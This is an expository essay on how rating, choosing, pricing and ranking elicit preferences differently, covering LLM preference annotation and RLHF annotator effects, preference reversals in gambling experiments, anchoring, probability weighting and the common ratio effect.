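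Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not make comparisons by first giving each item a score. Their results rule out the idea that a choice contains the same errors as two reported scores, but people might still form an impression of each item, compare the impressions, and add errors only when they turn an impression into a number. Someone may know that Seattle is farther from Miami than from Portland without being able to estimate either distance in miles. If she always converted impressions into miles by the same increasing rule, her estimates would keep the right order. The additional errors suggest that the conversion varies from one item to the next.

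A score can be less accurate than a choice and still be useful, because it contains more information. Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers and estimated the true values for three of the tasks. For distances, estimates based on choices had about half the squared error of those based on scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.350 for scores and 0.358 for choices. Choices gave a better ordering in all three tasks.

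### When ratings and choices disagree

The early study by Bansal and colleagues, in which ratings and choices disagreed on about 59% of 500 human comparisons, seems to provide even stronger evidence that the two methods measure different things. Its results show which kinds of disagreement produced that figure:

| | Choice: tie | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
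| **Ratings: response 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: response 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods agree in 40.6% of comparisons (the diagonal from top left to bottom right). In another 45.0%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. These cases make up about three quarters of the disagreement, and a 7-point scale will produce many of them even if the rater's opinion never changes. In the remaining 14.2%, the methods gave opposite winners. That is about a third of the 41.5% of comparisons where both methods gave a winner.

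A third is well below the half we would expect if the two methods' winners were unrelated, but it is still a lot. Different people may have done the two tasks, and differences between the groups could produce some of the reversals. Zhao and colleagues describe the ratings and choices as coming from the same annotators, but Bansal and colleagues' appendix reports 26 people, 13 for each task.

This explanation doesn't apply to the study's LLM judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made both the ratings and the choices. Across 42,000 comparisons, its ratings and choices disagreed 58% of the time. Where both produced a winner, the winners differed in about 38% of comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model and may not be a good guide to current models or to people, but its results show that a single judge can reverse its own order when it switches between rating and choosing.

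Random error is another possible reason, since people often change their minds even when the method stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Some of the other answers may have been ties, and the sample is small, but this much inconsistency could account for a large share of Bansal and colleagues' reversals. The reversed pairs also had closer ratings, which differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both methods picked the same winner.

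Bansal and colleagues tried a third method, in which people saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the separate ratings about which response was better in 58% of 500 comparisons, almost as often as the choices had. So this much disagreement can arise even when people give scores both times. Seeing the responses together may change the judgment, or repeated ratings may be very noisy. The researchers did not have the same people repeat the separate ratings, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

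A few annotators' explanations suggest how seeing responses together might affect judgments. In one task, the chatbot had to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling", with detailed rules about its length and answer. Neither response contained a blank. Three people who rated the first response gave it 4, 4 and 5 for following some of the instructions, while the second got 2, 1 and 2 for breaking many of them. Three others compared the responses, and two preferred the second. One of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". The raters seem to have checked each response against the rules, while this person judged the first on a quality that became noticeable only next to the alternative. This is only an illustration, since there were three people per task and the researchers selected the examples.

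Length did not explain the choices. In 1,800 comparisons, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and longer responses did not get higher ratings. However, the model could write at most 128 tokens (pieces of words) per response, which left little room for very long answers. Bansal and colleagues also caution that their result does not mean people never favor length.

The reward model trained on choices did better than the one trained on ratings only when annotators compared responses directly. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. Human annotators compared these picks with responses from an older OpenAI model. A randomly selected response won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-based pick 39.2%, and the choice-based pick 45.1%. When other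 annotations used ratings to decide the winner, the choice-based advantage disappeared, with gains of about 5 points for the ratings-based picks and about 4 for the choice-based ones.

### When the rater's priorities change

A tired rater may become stricter, or her priorities may change. Suppose response A scores 6 for accuracy and 2 for polish, while B scores 4 and 5. In the morning, she gives polish half as much weight as accuracy, so A's total is 7 and B's is 6.5. If by evening she has only become stricter and takes two points off each total, A still wins, 5 to 4.5. If instead she is in a hurry and gives polish as much weight as accuracy, B wins, 9 to 8. A side-by-side choice therefore removes the effect of her strictness but keeps the effect of her changed priorities.

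Ghafouri and colleagues warn that annotators under time pressure may judge responses by superficial features. When a response has both strengths and weaknesses, people may judge it by whichever quality stands out. The researchers recommend separate ratings for specific qualities, or clear instructions about how to weigh them. They also suggest flagging unusually fast judgments for review.

Fatigue can make people less attentive without changing their priorities. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear trend for two annotators. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Someone who repeats a label without thinking is no longer using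 a consistent scale, and asking her to choose between texts instead would not restore her attention.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for changes in annotators' priorities and suggest that sustained stress might make annotators favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If 20% of choices came from annotators under such stress, and it raised their chance of picking the more validating response by 15 percentage points, a pair that would otherwise split 50 to 50 would split 53 to 47. A reward model that fit this split exactly would score the more validating response about 0.12 higher.

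Collecting more choices under the same conditions would not reduce this gap. If annotators share an employer and similar working conditions, their errors may also be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a within-group correlation of 0.1, could provide only as much independent information as 48 people. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not increase it.

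All of these numbers are illustrative. The paper reports no data and offers a hypothesis, a method and a plan for a pilot study. The pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model to test whether measures of emotional style are reliable, not whether stress caused any differences. Evidence of psychological strain in this kind of work comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that the strain changes the choices used in RLHF.

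Testing the idea directly would require records of individual annotators' choices over time, which companies rarely publish. A company could show annotators the same pairs early and late in a shift and collect both ratings and choices. If the ratings fall but the choices stay the same, the annotators have probably become stricter. If their choices move consistently toward warmer or more polished responses, their priorities have probably changed.

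## Anchoring on numbers and preference reversals

People can also value something by naming a price for it. A bet's price is in the same unit as its prize, and people may put a higher price on one of two bets but choose the other. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) was among the first papers to demonstrate this.

In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a male student considered two bets for points. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he would lose 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400, and otherwise he would lose 100. He chose B all three times. When he priced the bets, he put B at 400 points each time, but he put A at 500, then 650, then 550.

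In a preference reversal, someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. People usually choose the safer bet, which offers a good chance of a small prize, but put the higher price on the long shot, which offers a small chance of a large one. The standard in this section is consistency, meaning that a person should put the same bet first whether choosing between the bets or pricing them.

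People can lose points through preference reversals. If A is worth 550 points to the student, someone could sell him A for 550, let him swap it for B, which he prefers, and then buy B from him for 400. He would again have no bet, but 150 fewer points.

### From imaginary bets to real ones

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of 12 pairs and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They did not play for money. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets have an expected value, or average payout over many plays, of about $3.95.

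In the six pairs the researchers reported in detail, the students chose the safer bet about half the time. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Only 29 students ever did the opposite, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safer bet. The students had also marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and these preferences were just as strong when their prices later contradicted them.

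In a second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay for a bet, which made them more cautious about long shots. The usual reversal occurred in 27% of cases, down from 43% in the first experiment, while the opposite reversal rose from 3% to 13%.

The third experiment used a roulette wheel and real money. After a student named his selling price, the wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, he played the bet. Asking for more than the bet was worth to him could only make him miss a good offer, so his best strategy was to name an honest price. The researchers also reminded each of the 14 students of his earlier answers before he gave his final ones. The usual reversal still occurred in 32% of cases and the opposite one in 5%.

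The researchers then tried to talk 11 of the students out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how someone could take their points in repeated trades. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

Economists suspected that the experiments were at fault. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott used stronger incentives and stricter controls. According to *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017), Grether and Plott had expected the reversals to disappear or at least become much rarer, but the reversals persisted. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also reported reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

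### Starting from the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by how people set a price. Someone who likes a bet starts with the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the risk. If she doesn't lower it enough, her price stays too close to the prize. This error is called anchoring. A choice between two bets has no such starting point.

Suppose the right price for each bet in the pair above is its expected value, and a person makes only 80% of the necessary adjustment. She moves from $4 to $3.96 for the safer bet, which is almost exactly right, and from $16 to $6.35 for the long shot, which is about $2.40 too high.

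The second experiment supports this account. Across 49 pairs, more people priced the long shot higher when its prize exceeded the safer bet's by a wider margin (a correlation of 0.55). The size of the prizes was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

Anchoring raises the price people put on the long shot more than the price they put on the safer bet, so it is an item-specific bias and can change the order of the two bets. Sorting the bets by price would keep this error. Choosing between them avoids it only to the extent that people compare the bets without pricing them first.

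The anchoring seems to come from answering in money, rather than from giving a number at all. Lichtenstein and Slovic report from earlier work that when people rate how attractive a bet is, the ratings depend mainly on the probabilities, as choices do.

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested this by changing the unit in which people valued bets. Their 60 participants priced some bets in money. In another task, they received cash and stated the lowest chance of winning a prize for which they would trade it. For example, someone with $8 might ask for a 75% chance of $12. Reversals in the usual direction occurred in 45% of comparisons when participants answered in money and 17% when they answered in probabilities.

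These figures overstate the improvement, because each pair in the probability task allowed a reversal in only one direction, and one of the five pairs ruled out the usual direction. Reversals in either direction fell from 48% to 27%. People also contradicted themselves in other ways more often in the probability task, such as by asking for a better chance at the same prize in return for less cash. Collins and James conclude that an answer can match people's choices better without being more rational.

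### How much random choice can explain

People do not always make the same choice when they face the same options twice, and this alone can produce lopsided results. In Loomes and Pogrebna's example, 100 people value two bets equally on average, but are less certain about the long shot. Each person chooses between each bet and a sum of cash slightly above that average value. They take the long shot over the cash 27% of the time, but the safer bet only 7% of the time.

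She picks the long shot over the cash, the cash over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot with probability 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. She makes the three opposite choices with probability 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3%. The usual pattern would appear about five times as often as its opposite, even though nobody consistently prefers either bet.

Loomes and Pogrebna tested whether this explains real reversals by estimating what bets were worth to people without asking for a price. In their second experiment, 184 people chose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of cash, and the researchers looked for the sum at which each person would take the bet half the time. The long shot was a 25% chance of £50, and the safer bet was an 80% chance of £12. The same people also valued both bets directly with a slider and chose between them eight times.

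The values inferred from repeated choices contradicted the direct choices of only 13 people, 12 of them in the usual direction. The slider values contradicted the direct choices of 118 people, 117 of them in the usual direction. Eighty-five people chose the safer bet all eight times, even though their typical slider value for the long shot was above £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

People valued the long shot at £18.32 on average when they used the slider, but their choices implied an average value of £6.55. The figures for the safer bet were much closer, at £8.87 and £8.18. The slider started at zero for both bets, so its starting position can't explain why people set it so high for the long shot.

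People who put a high price on one long shot usually put a high price on another (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the high prices were not just careless answers. But the price people put on a long shot was only weakly related to the value their choices implied for the same bet (0.165). People apparently price bets in a fairly consistent way that differs from how they choose. Loomes and Pogrebna do not claim that either method reveals people's true preferences.

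Random choice may explain many of the reversals that remain when people don't answer in money. Collins and James fitted a model of random choice to each participant's answers. For the money prices, it predicted about 21% usual reversals and 20% opposite ones, far from the actual 45% and 3%. For the probability answers, it predicted 23% and 10%, much closer to the actual 17% and 10%.

### Reading a price off a ranking

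Bateman, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Can ranking techniques elicit robust values?*, tried to obtain prices from a full ranking instead of asking people to name them. In their first experiment, students ranked ten bets, each shown on a strip of card, from best to worst. They then inserted ten more strips, showing sums of cash from £2 to £12, into the ranking. If a student placed a bet between £6 and £7, the researchers valued it at £6.50.

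Each student ranked two sets of four bets, one of safer bets and the other of long shots. Students also named a selling price for each of the eight bets and chose between the two bets in each of four pairs. They had a reason to rank honestly, because the researchers might draw two bets at random and let them play the one they had ranked higher.

The researchers analyzed the answers of 154 students, after excluding those who had repeatedly put smaller sums above larger ones. The number of usable answers varies by pair:

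| Safer bet and long shot | Usual reversals, pricing | Usual reversals, ranking | Opposite reversals, pricing | Opposite reversals, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of £12, 10% of £60 | 42 of 147 | 28 of 151 | 6 | 8 |
| 85% of £10, 15% of £45 | 35 of 137 | 16 of 144 | 4 | 12 |
| 90% of £9, 20% of £35 | 26 of 127 | 22 of 141 | 10 | 12 |
| 95% of £8, 30% of £25 | 36 of 116 | 31 of 130 | 6 | 2 |

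Across all four pairs, usual reversals fell from 26% of answers to 17%. In the second pair, they fell by more than half and were nearly balanced by opposite ones. But in the last two pairs, the number of usual reversals barely changed, and in the fourth they still outnumbered opposite ones by 31 to 2.

### When the other bets change the value

The two sets also had two bets in common, and on average the students valued both more highly when most of the other bets were worse. They valued a 40% chance of £18 at an average of £5.80 when most of the other bets were better, and £8.64 when most were worse. Of the 154 students, 121 valued it more highly among the poor bets and only 17 valued it lower. The value of the other shared bet, a 55% chance of £13, rose from £5.82 to £8.40.

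Bateman and colleagues compare this to the range-frequency effect, in which the value people give an item depends partly on its rank among the items around it. A student who alternated bets and sums of cash in the ranking would show an extreme version, placing the second-best bet between £12 and £10 and the eighth-best between £5 and £4, whatever the bets were. The 40% chance of £18 had an average rank of 2.3 among the poor bets and 8.3 among the good ones. Its value was higher among the poor bets, as it would be with alternation, but the difference was smaller.

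The effect also helps explain the uneven results for reversals. The 30% chance of £25 was usually near the top of its set, which would have raised its value and made the usual reversal more likely. The 15% chance of £45 ranked lower in its set than the 85% chance of £10 did in the other set, so the effect favored the safer bet. The other bets in the sets therefore account for part of the apparent success in the second pair and part of the failure in the fourth.

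Bateman and colleagues describe an earlier study of road injuries in which changing the other injuries on a list changed the scores people gave three injuries, but not the order in which they ranked those three. In that study, *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion* by Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee, people ranked nine health outcomes and then scored them from 0 for death to 100 for normal health. The three injuries appeared in two versions of the list. Most of the other injuries were mild in one version and permanently disfiguring or disabling in the other. The three injuries got lower scores when most of the others were mild.

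The two bets that appeared in both of Bateman and colleagues' sets also kept the same order on average, with the 40% chance of £18 slightly ahead each time. But their position changed relative to the sums of cash, which served as a scale, much as the numbers from 0 to 100 did for the injuries. A shift that affects all the bets similarly can move a bet past a fixed sum without changing the order of the bets. A ranking is therefore safer for deciding which of two bets someone prefers than for deciding how much either is worth, although the surrounding items can sometimes change the order too.

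### Giving both bets the same companions

In their second experiment, Bateman and colleagues tried to separate the two distortions. They compared safer bets and long shots from sets in which the other seven bets were identical. The 149 students whose answers they analyzed ranked the bets and sums of cash together, instead of ranking the bets first. Each ranking contained 11 bets and 14 sums, from £2 to £15.

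The other bets still affected the values, but less than before. The largest change for a bet that appeared in every set was £1.67, less than 18% of its average value, compared with 36–40% in the first experiment. Long shots were more sensitive than safer bets. Better accompanying bets lowered the value of one long shot by £1.00, but no safer bet changed by more than £0.21. People may be less sure what a long shot is worth, which would make its value easier to influence.

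The accompanying bets had the least effect when both groups of bets appeared with seven fairly good ones. In that comparison, usual reversals significantly outnumbered opposite ones in only one of eight pairs. The comparison with seven mostly poor bets was less clear, with significantly more usual reversals in three pairs and significantly more opposite ones in one.

The imbalance may have persisted even where it was not significant, since each comparison included only about 75 students per pair. Across the eight pairs in the first comparison, there were 60 usual reversals and 41 opposite ones. With both comparisons combined, the usual reversal made up just under 10% of answers and the opposite one about 6%. Bateman and colleagues cite an average of 28% for the usual reversal across earlier studies. That average is only roughly comparable with the 10% here, because the second experiment used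 different bets and did not ask the students to name prices.

Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, provide more direct evidence that ranking prevents overpricing. They compared a pricing task with two ranking tasks, one of which never mentioned prices, and found that ranking greatly reduced reversals. In their model, the price someone names for a bet equals its value to them plus a random error, which is positive on average for long shots. The randomness produces reversals in both directions, and the upward bias makes the usual kind more common.

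The time people took to choose fits this explanation. People tend to decide more slowly when two options seem nearly equal, which is also when a small error can reverse their order. They took longer to make choices that conflicted with their valuations than choices that agreed with them. This was still true when ranking had removed most of the overpricing, so some reversals probably still came from uncertainty about close pairs.

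### Reversals in judgments about health

Ranking also reduces preference reversals outside monetary bets. Oliver (2006), in *Further evidence of preference reversals*, asked people about different distributions of life expectancy. When he inferred their values from a ranking instead of asking for them directly, reversals were less substantial and less systematic. He recommended similar tests with more realistic descriptions of health.

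Rankings can still disagree with choices even when neither task involves naming a number. For *A New Preference Reversal in Health Utility Measurement*, Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades (2007) interviewed 300 people in Spain about life after a stroke. Participants first ranked several health states, including death. They then chose between two treatments, each with a 75% chance of a full recovery. The patient would die if the first treatment failed, but would live with one of the other health states if the second failed.

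The treatments differed only in what happened if they failed, so someone who ranked a health state above death should have chosen the treatment that risked that state. In one state, a person needed help with walking or with basic activities such as washing and eating. Of the 150 people asked about it, 49 ranked it above death but chose the treatment that risked death.

A second experiment replaced the ranking with choices, and the contradiction remained, so the ranking format was not the cause. Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades suggest that people may have anticipated disappointment if a treatment failed, or that ethical beliefs about the value of life may have affected their answers.

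## Probability weighting

People can misjudge a bet even when they don't put a price on it. They often treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller, which psychologists call probability weighting. This section judges such choices against expected utility, the rule that each possible result should count in proportion to its probability. The rule lets people value the results however they like, so someone who takes a sure £10 over a 50% chance of £25 because the first £10 matters more to her than the next £15 is not distorting the probabilities.

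### How much a chance counts

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people replace probabilities with "decision weights", which are usually lower than the probabilities but can be higher when the chance is small. They suggested that this might contribute to the appeal of both gambling and insurance. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, later gave the weights a formula. A chance *p* of winning a prize gets the weight

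w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The number γ sets the strength of the distortion. If γ is 1, every chance gets its true weight. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains was 0.61, which produces these weights:

| Chance | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 13.2% | 18.6% | 29.1% | 42.1% | 56.8% | 71.2% | 79.3% |

People give too much weight to chances below about 34% and too little to chances above that. A change in probability affects the weight most near 0 and 100%. Raising a chance from 0 to 5% adds 13.2 points of weight, and raising it from 95% to 100% adds 20.7, but raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 2.6.

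The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed them a bet and seven sure sums of money, and they chose between the bet and each sum. They then did the same with seven sums from a narrower range. The researchers took the point where a student switched as the bet's value to that student. The median value was $14 for a 5% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $5, and $78 for a 95% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $95.

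Tversky and Kahneman found probability weighting in students' choices. The students never named a price, so the distortion cannot come from anchoring on the prize while setting one. Asking for choices is therefore not enough to remove it.

### When weighting changes the order

If two bets have the same prize, weighting cannot reverse their order, because the bets differ only in probability and the weighting function w is strictly increasing. For example, a 20% chance of £20 gets a weight of 26.1%, and a 15% chance of £20 gets 22.7%. People rarely get these comparisons wrong. Loomes (2006), in *The Improbability of a General, Rational and Descriptively Adequate Theory of Decision*, describes an experiment in which 92 people answered five such questions twice and picked the worse bet in 13 of 920 choices.

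Probability weighting can change the order of options when their prizes differ. Suppose someone values money linearly, so that £100 is worth ten times as much to her as £10. If she gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.132, then a 5% chance of £100 is worth £13.20 to her. She chooses it over a sure £10, although its expected value is only £5.

In general, suppose one bet offers a chance *p* of winning *x*, and the other offers a smaller chance *q* of a larger prize *y*. The first has the higher expected value if *px* is greater than *qy*, which is the same as saying that *p*/*q* is greater than *y*/*x*. The second has the higher weighted value if *y*/*x* is greater than w(*p*)/w(*q*). Weighting therefore puts the worse bet first whenever

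w(p)/w(q) < y/x < p/q.

In the example, the prizes differ by a factor of 10, the chances by a factor of 20, and the weights by a factor of about 7.6. Any sure sum between £5 and £13.20 would rank below the 5% chance when it should rank above it. With large chances, the error favors the safer option. A 95% chance of £100 has a weighted value of £79.30, so a sure £85 ranks above it.

These reversals depend partly on how people value money. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that each extra dollar counts slightly less than the one before. With their estimate, the 5% chance of £100 is worth about £9.98 to a typical person, which is almost the same as the sure £10 but still more than a sure £8.

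If people weight probabilities by a fixed function, ranking more bets at once should not reduce the bias. Each bet has one weighted value, so a person who ranks ten bets sorts them by the same values she would use to choose between any two. If ranking and choosing produce different orders, something other than a fixed weighting function must be involved.

### The common ratio effect

Much of the evidence for probability weighting comes from the common ratio effect, a pattern that Kahneman and Tversky made widely known. Many people prefer a sure £30 to an 80% chance of £40, but prefer a 20% chance of £40 to a 25% chance of £30. The chances in the second pair are those in the first divided by four. This shrinks both expected utilities by the same proportion, so anyone who prefers the £30 in the first pair should also prefer it in the second. The effect is named for the ratio between the two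 chances, which is the same in both pairs.

Probability weighting can produce this switch in preference. If value is linear in money, the 80% chance of £40 has a weighted value of £24.30, well below the sure £30. In the second pair, the £30 bet has a weighted value of £8.70 and the £40 bet £10.40, so the preference switches to the £40 bet. The first choice is the mistake here, because the £40 bet has the higher expected value in both pairs.

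In *Testing for Independence while Allowing for Probabilistic Choice*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2014) gave 81 people both of these choices four times, mixed in with others. Each time, between 36 and 46 people switched in the usual direction and one or two in the opposite direction.

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reexamined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the effect depended systematically on the design of the experiment. For example, researchers were more likely to observe it when they divided the chances by a larger number or when the smaller prize was closer to the larger one.

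### Three experiments on ranking and choice

If weighting causes the common ratio effect, the effect should be just as strong when people rank the bets. Bateman, Day, Loomes and Sugden (2005) tested this in three experiments, reported in the University of East Anglia working paper *Ranking versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences*. The copy on the University of Warwick's website is anonymous, but Loomes names the four authors in his list of references.

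In the first two experiments, described in the previous section, people arranged strips of card showing bets and sums of money. They also chose between some of the same bets in pairs, with the same incentive to answer honestly.

In the first experiment, the researchers looked for the common ratio effect in four sets of bets. The table shows how many of the 153 or 154 people switched from the safer to the riskier option when the chances shrank (the usual direction), and how many did the opposite:

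| Larger chances | Smaller chances | Usual, choice | Opposite, choice | Usual, ranking | Opposite, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure £9 or 50% of £25 | 20% of £9 or 10% of £25 | 39 | 9 | 30 | 23 |
| Sure £9 or 75% of £15 | 20% of £9 or 15% of £15 | 55 | 10 | 29 | 27 |
| Sure £6 or 60% of £15 | 25% of £6 or 15% of £15 | 30 | 17 | 22 | 31 |
| Sure £6 or 80% of £9 | 25% of £6 or 20% of £9 | 62 | 13 | 27 | 37 |

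When people chose between two bets at a time, the usual switches significantly outnumbered the opposite ones in all four sets. When they ranked the bets, the difference was not significant in any set.

But ranking hardly made people more consistent. Across the four sets, people broke the rule 235 times when choosing and 226 times when ranking. The violations were just divided more evenly when people ranked, with 108 in the usual direction and 118 in the opposite one, compared with 186 and 49 when they chose. We would expect random error to produce a fairly even split, although different systematic errors could also offset each other.

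The second experiment used three new sets of bets. The effect was significant in all three sets when people chose, but in only one when they ranked. This time total violations also fell, from 46% of answers to 32%.

In both experiments, the largest and most consistent changes came from pairs of bets with small chances of winning, where people were more cautious when ranking than when choosing. For example, 44 people in the first experiment chose a 15% chance of £15 over a 20% chance of £9 but ranked them the other way round, and only eight did the reverse. The effect also depended on the other bets in the list. In the second experiment, people compared a 15% chance of £25 with a 10% chance of £35. When the pair appeared in one list, ranking moved 28 people toward the safer bet and nine toward the riskier one. In another list, it moved 26 toward the safer bet and 21 toward the riskier one.

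The third experiment tested 12 sets of bets with 100 people. The usual effect was significant in eight sets under choice and five under ranking. Ranking weakened it most in the six sets where the smaller chances differed by only five percentage points, such as 20% and 15%. All six showed the effect under choice. Under ranking, three did, two showed no significant difference, and one showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

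Ranking barely weakened the effect in two other sets, where the smaller chances differed by ten points. One compared an 80% chance of £15 with a 40% chance of £40, and then a 20% chance of £15 with a 10% chance of £40. In this set, ranking reduced the number of violations but left them just as lopsided, with usual switches outnumbering opposite ones by 29 to 11 when people chose and by 23 to 5 when they ranked.

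### Ignoring small differences

Bateman and colleagues attribute much of the common ratio effect to people ignoring differences in probability that seem small when they compare two bets. A sure thing and an 80% chance are clearly different, so people weigh the extra risk against the larger prize, but a 25% and a 20% chance may seem nearly the same, so they choose the larger prize. The economists Ariel Rubinstein and Jonathan Leland had developed this idea, called similarity theory, to explain violations of expected utility.

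People switched more often when the smaller chances were closer together, which fits the shortcut. In the first experiment, people who had chosen the safer option when the chances were large switched to the riskier one 79% of the time if the smaller chances differed by five points and 64% of the time if they differed by ten. In the second experiment, the figures were 84% and 57%.

The shortcut can also produce cycles. Suppose someone compares a 25% chance of £6, a 20% chance of £9 and a 15% chance of £15, two at a time. She takes the £9 bet over the £6 bet and the £15 bet over the £9 bet, because the chances in each pair are only five percentage points apart. But the chances in the £6 and £15 bets are ten points apart, which may be enough to make her take the safer £6 bet. In the first experiment, 17 of 159 people made these three choices, and only five made the opposite cycle. In the second,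 the predicted cycles were at least five times as common as the opposite ones in each of four overlapping groups of three bets. In the third, they were significantly more common in all eight groups of small-chance bets.

A weighting function cannot produce these cycles, because it gives each bet a single value. A ranking cannot contain a cycle either, so anyone whose choices would form one has to reverse at least one of them to rank the bets. Ranking may also discourage the shortcut more directly, because people see a wide range of chances and prizes together and may consider each bet as a whole.

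The cycles cannot account for all of the change, because only 17 people made the predicted cycle, while 44 became more cautious about a single pair from the same three bets. The shortcut could have affected many of the others without producing a full cycle, but the experiment does not show how many.

Loomes and Pogrebna tested probability weighting against similarity theory more directly, with 67 other people. In one series, participants chose between a sure £20 and a 60% chance of £40. The researchers then halved both chances, to 50% and 30%, and halved them again, to 25% and 15%. Someone who values money linearly and uses the 1992 weights narrowly prefers the sure £20, because the gamble is worth about £19 to her. After the first halving, the chance of £20 is worth £8.40 and the chance of £40 is worth £12.70, so she switches to the larger prize. She stays with it after the second halving.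 Similarity theory predicts more switching at the second halving, when the gap between the chances shrinks from 20 points to ten.

Each person made 12 choices at each stage, covering three ratios between the chances. After the first halving, 17 people chose the riskier option more often and 35 chose it less often. After the second, 54 chose it more often and two less often. The usual weighting function therefore predicted the switch at the wrong stage, even though it can reproduce the overall effect.

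So the disappearance of the common ratio effect in the first experiment does not show that ranking removes probability weighting. Ranking may have removed a different distortion that produces the same pattern. Some evidence suggests that it may have weakened weighting as well. When people compared a sure £6 with an 80% chance of £9, 54 chose the sure sum but ranked the gamble higher, and 16 did the opposite. The third experiment found similar changes for two comparisons between a sure £10 and an 80% chance of a larger prize. Bateman and colleagues speculate that ranking may reduce the special attraction of certainty, but they describe the evidence as limited.

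Random error can also make more people switch in the usual direction than in the opposite one, even without a common ratio effect in their underlying preferences. In an example from Loomes and Pogrebna, people value two options equally on average in both the original and the scaled-down form, but are less decisive about the scaled-down pair. If the sure sum is slightly more attractive than the gamble, 24 of 100 people would switch in the usual direction and five in the opposite one. But this kind of error cannot reverse the majority's preference, as happened in the choice between £30 and an 80% chance of £40. A clear majority preferred the sure sum every time, and an equally clear majority preferred the gamble once the chances were smaller.

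Economists still disagree about how much of the effect reflects preferences rather than error. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that choices reveal little about the underlying preferences without strong assumptions about error. They had 900 people value the options instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation tests are biased. If error explains much of the effect, ranking may have changed the results by changing the amount of error, and the change would again be weak evidence about probability weighting.

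### Mixtures of two bets

The third experiment also looked at a different violation of expected utility. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets a sure £10 or a 60% chance of £20. Overall, she has a 50% chance of £10, a 30% chance of £20 and a 20% chance of nothing. Under expected utility, the value of this mixture is the average of the values of the two options, so she cannot like it more than both of them or less than both, a property called betweenness.

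Bateman and colleagues tested it with six groups of three bets, each containing two bets and a mixture of them. They left out people whose choices formed a cycle, which gives no order. In most groups, slightly more than half of the remaining people put the mixture in the middle. The others put it first more often than last. This imbalance was significant in four of the six groups when people chose and in all six when they ranked.

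Across the six groups, people put the mixture first 167 times and last 72 times when choosing, and first 176 times and last 53 times when ranking. The imbalance shrank in one group, from 35 first and 6 last to 30 first and 12 last, but ranking did not remove the pattern. The similarity shortcut does not predict this pattern, so the researchers had no reason to expect that weakening the shortcut would remove it.

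Some weighting models do predict it. In the 1992 theory, people weight the chance of winning at least a certain amount. Suppose £10 is worth 10 points to someone and £20 is worth 13.2. A 50% chance of £10 and a 30% chance of £20 then have about the same weighted value, 4.2 points. An equal mixture of these bets gives her a 40% chance of at least £10 and a 15% chance of £20. Those chances have weights of 0.370 and 0.227, so the mixture is worth

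10 × 0.370 + 3.2 × 0.227 ≈ 4.4 points.

The mixture comes first, and it would come first in a ranking too.

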